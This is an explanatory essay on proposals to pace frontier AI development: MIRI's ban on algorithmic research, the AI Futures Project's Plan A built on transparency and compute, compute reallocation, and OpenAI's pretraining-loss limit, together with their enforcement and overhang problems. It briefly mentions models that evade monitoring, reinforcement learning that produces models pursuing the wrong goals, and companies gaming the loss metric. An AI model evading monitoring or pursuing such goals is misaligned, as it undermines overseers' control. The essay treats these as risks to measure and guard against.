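Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, few enough to watch. Governments would interview them, run whistleblower programs and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that training runs between the two compute limits used only approved methods, such as those on a list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

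This last check is probably the most reliable, because a new idea can't be detected until someone uses it on a monitored chip. But it would also hinder useful work, because researchers would need approval before trying any unfamiliar design at that scale, including one that made models easier to understand.

*Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, accepts that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. It estimates that a ban on publishing new algorithms would still deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations, and police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest. If 30,000 people had the necessary skills, the remaining 0.1% would be 30 people, without salaries or large computers.

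Thirty people with AI agents could do much more than thirty people alone. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and want to stop training before anyone builds an AI that can do a large part of AI research. Otherwise, they argue, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. Claude Opus 5.5 can already choose some experiments more efficiently than experts, so a government that signed the agreement now might need those controls from the start. It could order companies to make their models refuse such work, but it couldn't do the same for open weights that people have already downloaded. The limit of 16 chips would at least keep the agents' experiments small.

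Scher and colleagues would have the coalition enforce the agreement. Its members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to cover the whole world because a country that stopped alone would gain little time. They estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In 2025, they thought neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign.

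### Free inquiry and the power to police it

Governments have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave rise to the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified as soon as anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech. The government has also placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography.

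These rules covered narrower subjects than Article VIII does. A physicist could avoid bomb design and still have a career in physics, whereas much of machine learning consists of making models more capable or cheaper. Scher and colleagues hope the restriction will do almost no damage outside AI, but concede that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They would exempt systems built for one purpose, such as self-driving cars.

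They also concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and inspect computers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence and managed to control it might leave between one and ten people in charge of the world's most powerful technology. To reduce the risk of abuse, they suggest sharing the powers among several countries, defining them narrowly and making their use transparent.

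This answer will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but others will see the agreement as imposing definite losses now to prevent something that may be far off. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the losses, because societies require strict safeguards for nuclear power, which poses much smaller risks. That is a strong argument for doing something, but it doesn't show that a research ban would work.

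### Plan A: publish the research and slow the discoveries

Plan A also centers on a deal between the US and China, but it allows development to continue. In the scenario that presents it, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The plan's designers doubt that anyone can keep algorithms secret, because many of the most useful ones are short enough for researchers to memorize. Model weights are easier to protect. The plan would keep them inside guarded data centers and limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to get out, while an optimizer that fits on a page would take a few thousandths of a second.

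The designers very roughly estimate how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under different rules. About 67% would leak if companies published everything, and 47% if only American and Chinese auditors could see the research and they released edited reports. Confining the researchers to the data center and cutting off their communications might reduce the leak to 14%. Some progress doesn't leak even when everything is public, because it takes the form of huge datasets or depends on particular hardware. The designers say they aren't security experts, but if the 47% estimate is about right, restricting access to auditors would protect only a fifth more of the progress than publishing everything.

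They therefore propose what they call total research transparency. Anyone could see the code, designs and experimental results of every frontier project, and anyone could pay to run experiments on the latest models. The weights and some of the data would stay hidden.

Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR employee, explains why an outside evaluator would want full transparency. When METR assessed the risks at AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance and wait for answers that lawyers had checked. A friend of the blogger compared this to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. With full transparency, outsiders could look for themselves, including researchers at rival companies, who know best what to look for.

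Transparency could also weaken the incentive to develop risky designs. A company might now develop AI whose reasoning people can't read because it fears a competitor will do so first. If companies could see that no one else was trying, and knew that rivals would immediately copy any success, they would have less reason to develop it.

The leading companies would bear most of the losses. Planned Obsolescence says the plan would require the US to destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of its lead over China. It predicts that the world will end up with a more limited plan based on outside auditors.

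### Why Plan A relies on computing power

Publishing all research would be reckless if companies kept finding much better methods, because each one would be immediately available to anyone running a secret project. The plan therefore relies mainly on reducing the number of discoveries. The two governments could see a line of research developing and agree to ban it. They would also steer companies toward larger training runs and improvements that don't spread easily.

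Suppose the legal projects become ten times more powerful in a year. If the whole gain comes from published algorithms, a secret project also becomes ten times more powerful using the chips it already has. If the whole gain comes from new chips, the secret project falls behind by a factor of ten.

The deal also depends on governments being able to find the chips. In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. Verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

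The remaining 1% is still a lot of computing. A reader of the AI Futures Project's list of open questions cited the plan's median estimate for a secret project, the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At full speed, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about four days. The reader added that if one H100 can do roughly the work of a brain, a secret project with a brain-like design could run more than a million artificial brains. The AI Futures Project replied that the estimate doesn't account for detection, and that this danger is why the plan limits research on algorithms and lets computing grow.

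It is unclear how far governments could slow discovery. The AI Futures Project lists this as an open question, and says that if limits on large experiments don't slow software progress enough, the plan may need to limit total computing power instead. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that ordinary compute caps have to be very tight to slow algorithmic progress much. Unlike ordinary compute caps, Plan A would let regulators see what an experiment is for, so they could stop the ones that look for new methods.

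### Whether a new method would escape

One critic on LessWrong objected that Plan A would regulate giant data centers but let researchers keep talking freely. The critic argued that these researchers would probably find and publish a far more efficient learning method, making superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. The critic proposed nearly the opposite of what the plan recommends. Only researchers with a security clearance could learn about advanced methods, and spreading them would be a serious crime. American and Chinese officials would work inside each other's laboratories. As evidence that such rules can last, the critic cited US limits on what experts may publish about military radar, which have been in place since the Second World War.

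Defenders of the plan replied that it does try to slow algorithmic research, by regulating it and by removing the profit from secret discoveries. The critic thought the second method would achieve little, because most advances in AI, including the transformer, came from people who shared their ideas freely.

Another reader asked what would happen if the critic's rules worked and only the two governments knew of a very efficient method. Each government could then use the method in secret and suspect the other of doing the same, so the deal might collapse anyway. The critic didn't dispute this and wanted the restrictions mainly to buy time. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's designers, said he was open to stricter rules if there was political will for them, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

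The two sides disagree mostly about how likely such a discovery is. One participant thought small laboratories were unlikely to make it, since roughly 90% of algorithmic progress has depended on scale. But that figure, like Gundlach and colleagues' 88%, is based on past improvements to language models, and Byrnes expects the discovery to be a different kind of AI. If he is right, Plan A's openness would make one researcher's discovery available to everyone.

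### The chips that Plan A would leave idle

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the plan would pause software progress just before AI research began to accelerate itself, while companies went on building data centers. If the deal broke down, those data centers would make the acceleration much faster. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry wood to study and guide the fire, though he admits that the analogy is flawed.

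This is a compute overhang that governments would create on purpose. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the compute for research, an intelligence explosion would go about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the relationship also holds in the other direction, an explosion that would take a year on today's hardware would take two months with ten times as much compute, and about ten days with a hundred times as much. This calculation is crude because the estimate was made for cuts in compute, but it shows why it matters when a deal breaks down. A deal that failed after ten years could leave people less time to react than if there had never been one.

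Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction". As with nuclear weapons, each side would hesitate to break the deal if it expected to lose its own data centers. That might deter a government from cheating, but it would help less if both governments came to believe the danger had passed and dropped the deal together.

A different version of the plan would slow AI by limiting chips and let research on algorithms continue on the chips that remained. The AI Futures Project says this would be easier to enforce and would avoid building up a stockpile of chips that better algorithms could suddenly make more dangerous. But better algorithms would accumulate instead, and as they spread, they would make every hidden chip more useful.

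MIRI's agreement has a milder form of the same problem. It leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's models, but a country that left the agreement could immediately use those chips for training. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that monitoring better balanced safety with what governments might accept.

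In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a smaller step that wouldn't need a treaty. Companies would report how they divide their computing, auditors would check the reports, and research on capabilities could use no more than 15% of each company's computing. Larsen and Dean estimate that if this began in January 2027, it would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The companies could use the freed chips to serve customers, but could move them back to research if the arrangement ended.

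### A limit on pretraining loss

MIRI and the AI Futures Project both try to control what goes into AI, while Pachocki proposes to measure a result, the model's loss. Before post-training, a language model only gives a probability to every possible next token. To calculate its loss on a text, a developer takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. Using natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

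Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss is between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI would have taken eleven months to cross that range at the old rate, and would take about seven weeks at the new one.

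The curve may exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits it has little test data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would promise not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specific safety milestone, and would then set the next limit. One such milestone would be a replacement for monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning, a method he expects to become less reliable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that he doesn't say who would judge whether a company had complied. In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the US government require limits on how fast capabilities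 grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft had only one Republican backer in early December 2026 and was not law.

### Why it catches gains that a compute limit misses

Suppose a government forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and someone then finds a method that needs a tenth of the compute. A developer can then legally build a model that would once have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. If the government had instead forbidden training a model to a lower loss than the old method reached with 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer using the new method would reach that limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and have to stop.

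An official setting a loss limit doesn't need to know whether methods are improving threefold or 60-fold a year. The limit would also cover models trained with secret methods, as long as developers reported the loss honestly. Mowshowitz quotes one person who responded that loss is a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency seem to cause much of the speedup in AI research.

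Developers could obey such a limit without much guesswork, since they can measure the loss during training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) adds that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI publishing its own.

But the limit controls only how good the best models may become, and models at the limit would still get cheaper to train. With the compute needed falling threefold each year, training such a model would cost a ninth as much after two years, and more groups could afford it. The limit would therefore stop Pilz and colleagues' performance effect but not their access effect. A compute limit is easier to check because inspectors can count chips from outside, whereas they need access to the model to measure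 its loss.

### What a loss limit misses

Loss says nothing about reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan's figures, as given in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, show how much this leaves out:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | General capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
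| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit set between the last two models would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. It used 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to fit a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, the predicted score rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A loss limit would therefore at best cut the pace of progress by about half, leaving 52% of it in place (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

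Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to closed models or would hold under a limit. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so progress at a fixed loss might speed up, or it might slow down if reinforcement learning needs better pretrained models. Larsen and colleagues think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

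An average rate of progress also hides sudden jumps. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1 in the same year, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. If Kaplan's scores and Ivanov's index use the same scale, that gap equals more than two years of progress at the rate Ivanov found. A limit on loss would not detect the next invention of that size, just as a limit on compute would not have detected the transformer.

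Kaplan is also concerned about how companies would respond. They might put more work into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of Anthropic's reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, companies could also spend the time looking for better ways to train.

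### Making the number look worse

A company could also make its loss look worse without weakening its model, and Kaplan thinks this would be very easy. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have more trouble with a company that trained its model on a task other than predicting the next token and could give good reasons for doing so.

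Even honest figures can be hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose one company's model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 1.39. Another company's model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half. The whole word still has a probability of one quarter, but the average loss per token is 0.69. A limit on loss per token would stop the second company first, although its model predicts the text no better.

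A fairly simple solution to this problem is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in characters, or in some other unit that doesn't depend on the tokens. Ivanov used a measure of this kind. He also found that it made little difference whether he tested models on code, web pages or other text, which partly answers the worry that OpenAI's curve reflects only its models' growing focus on code.

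Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company could then hide less by manipulating one number. But overall ability is harder to define than loss, and the benchmarks that measure it soon go out of date.

### Methods that wait for the limit to rise

While a loss limit was in force, companies would still have a strong incentive to look for better pretraining methods, even though they couldn't yet use them to build better models. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang of algorithmic progress. If methods improved threefold a year and the limit held for two years, a company could then train its next model with nine times as much effective compute without buying more chips. In the meantime, a thief or a departing employee could take the methods elsewhere.

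Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining algorithms, which brings the proposal closer to Plan A. They still favor a loss limit even without limits on research, because the delay would be worthwhile unless the harm from catching up later outweighed the benefit of the extra time, and the companies might raise the limit only gradually. They also think that improving a shared standard, even a flawed one, would be easier than creating the first one.

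None of this would apply to the design that Byrnes expects, because a brain-like AI might never learn to predict text, and then it would have no pretraining loss to measure. Plan A would depend on nobody finding such a design outside the regulated data centers. MIRI's agreement does forbid the search for it, as research on paradigms beyond machine learning or on training with consumer hardware. But to enforce that ban, governments would have to know who was searching, and a list of frontier researchers might not include someone with a toy model and a few graphics cards.
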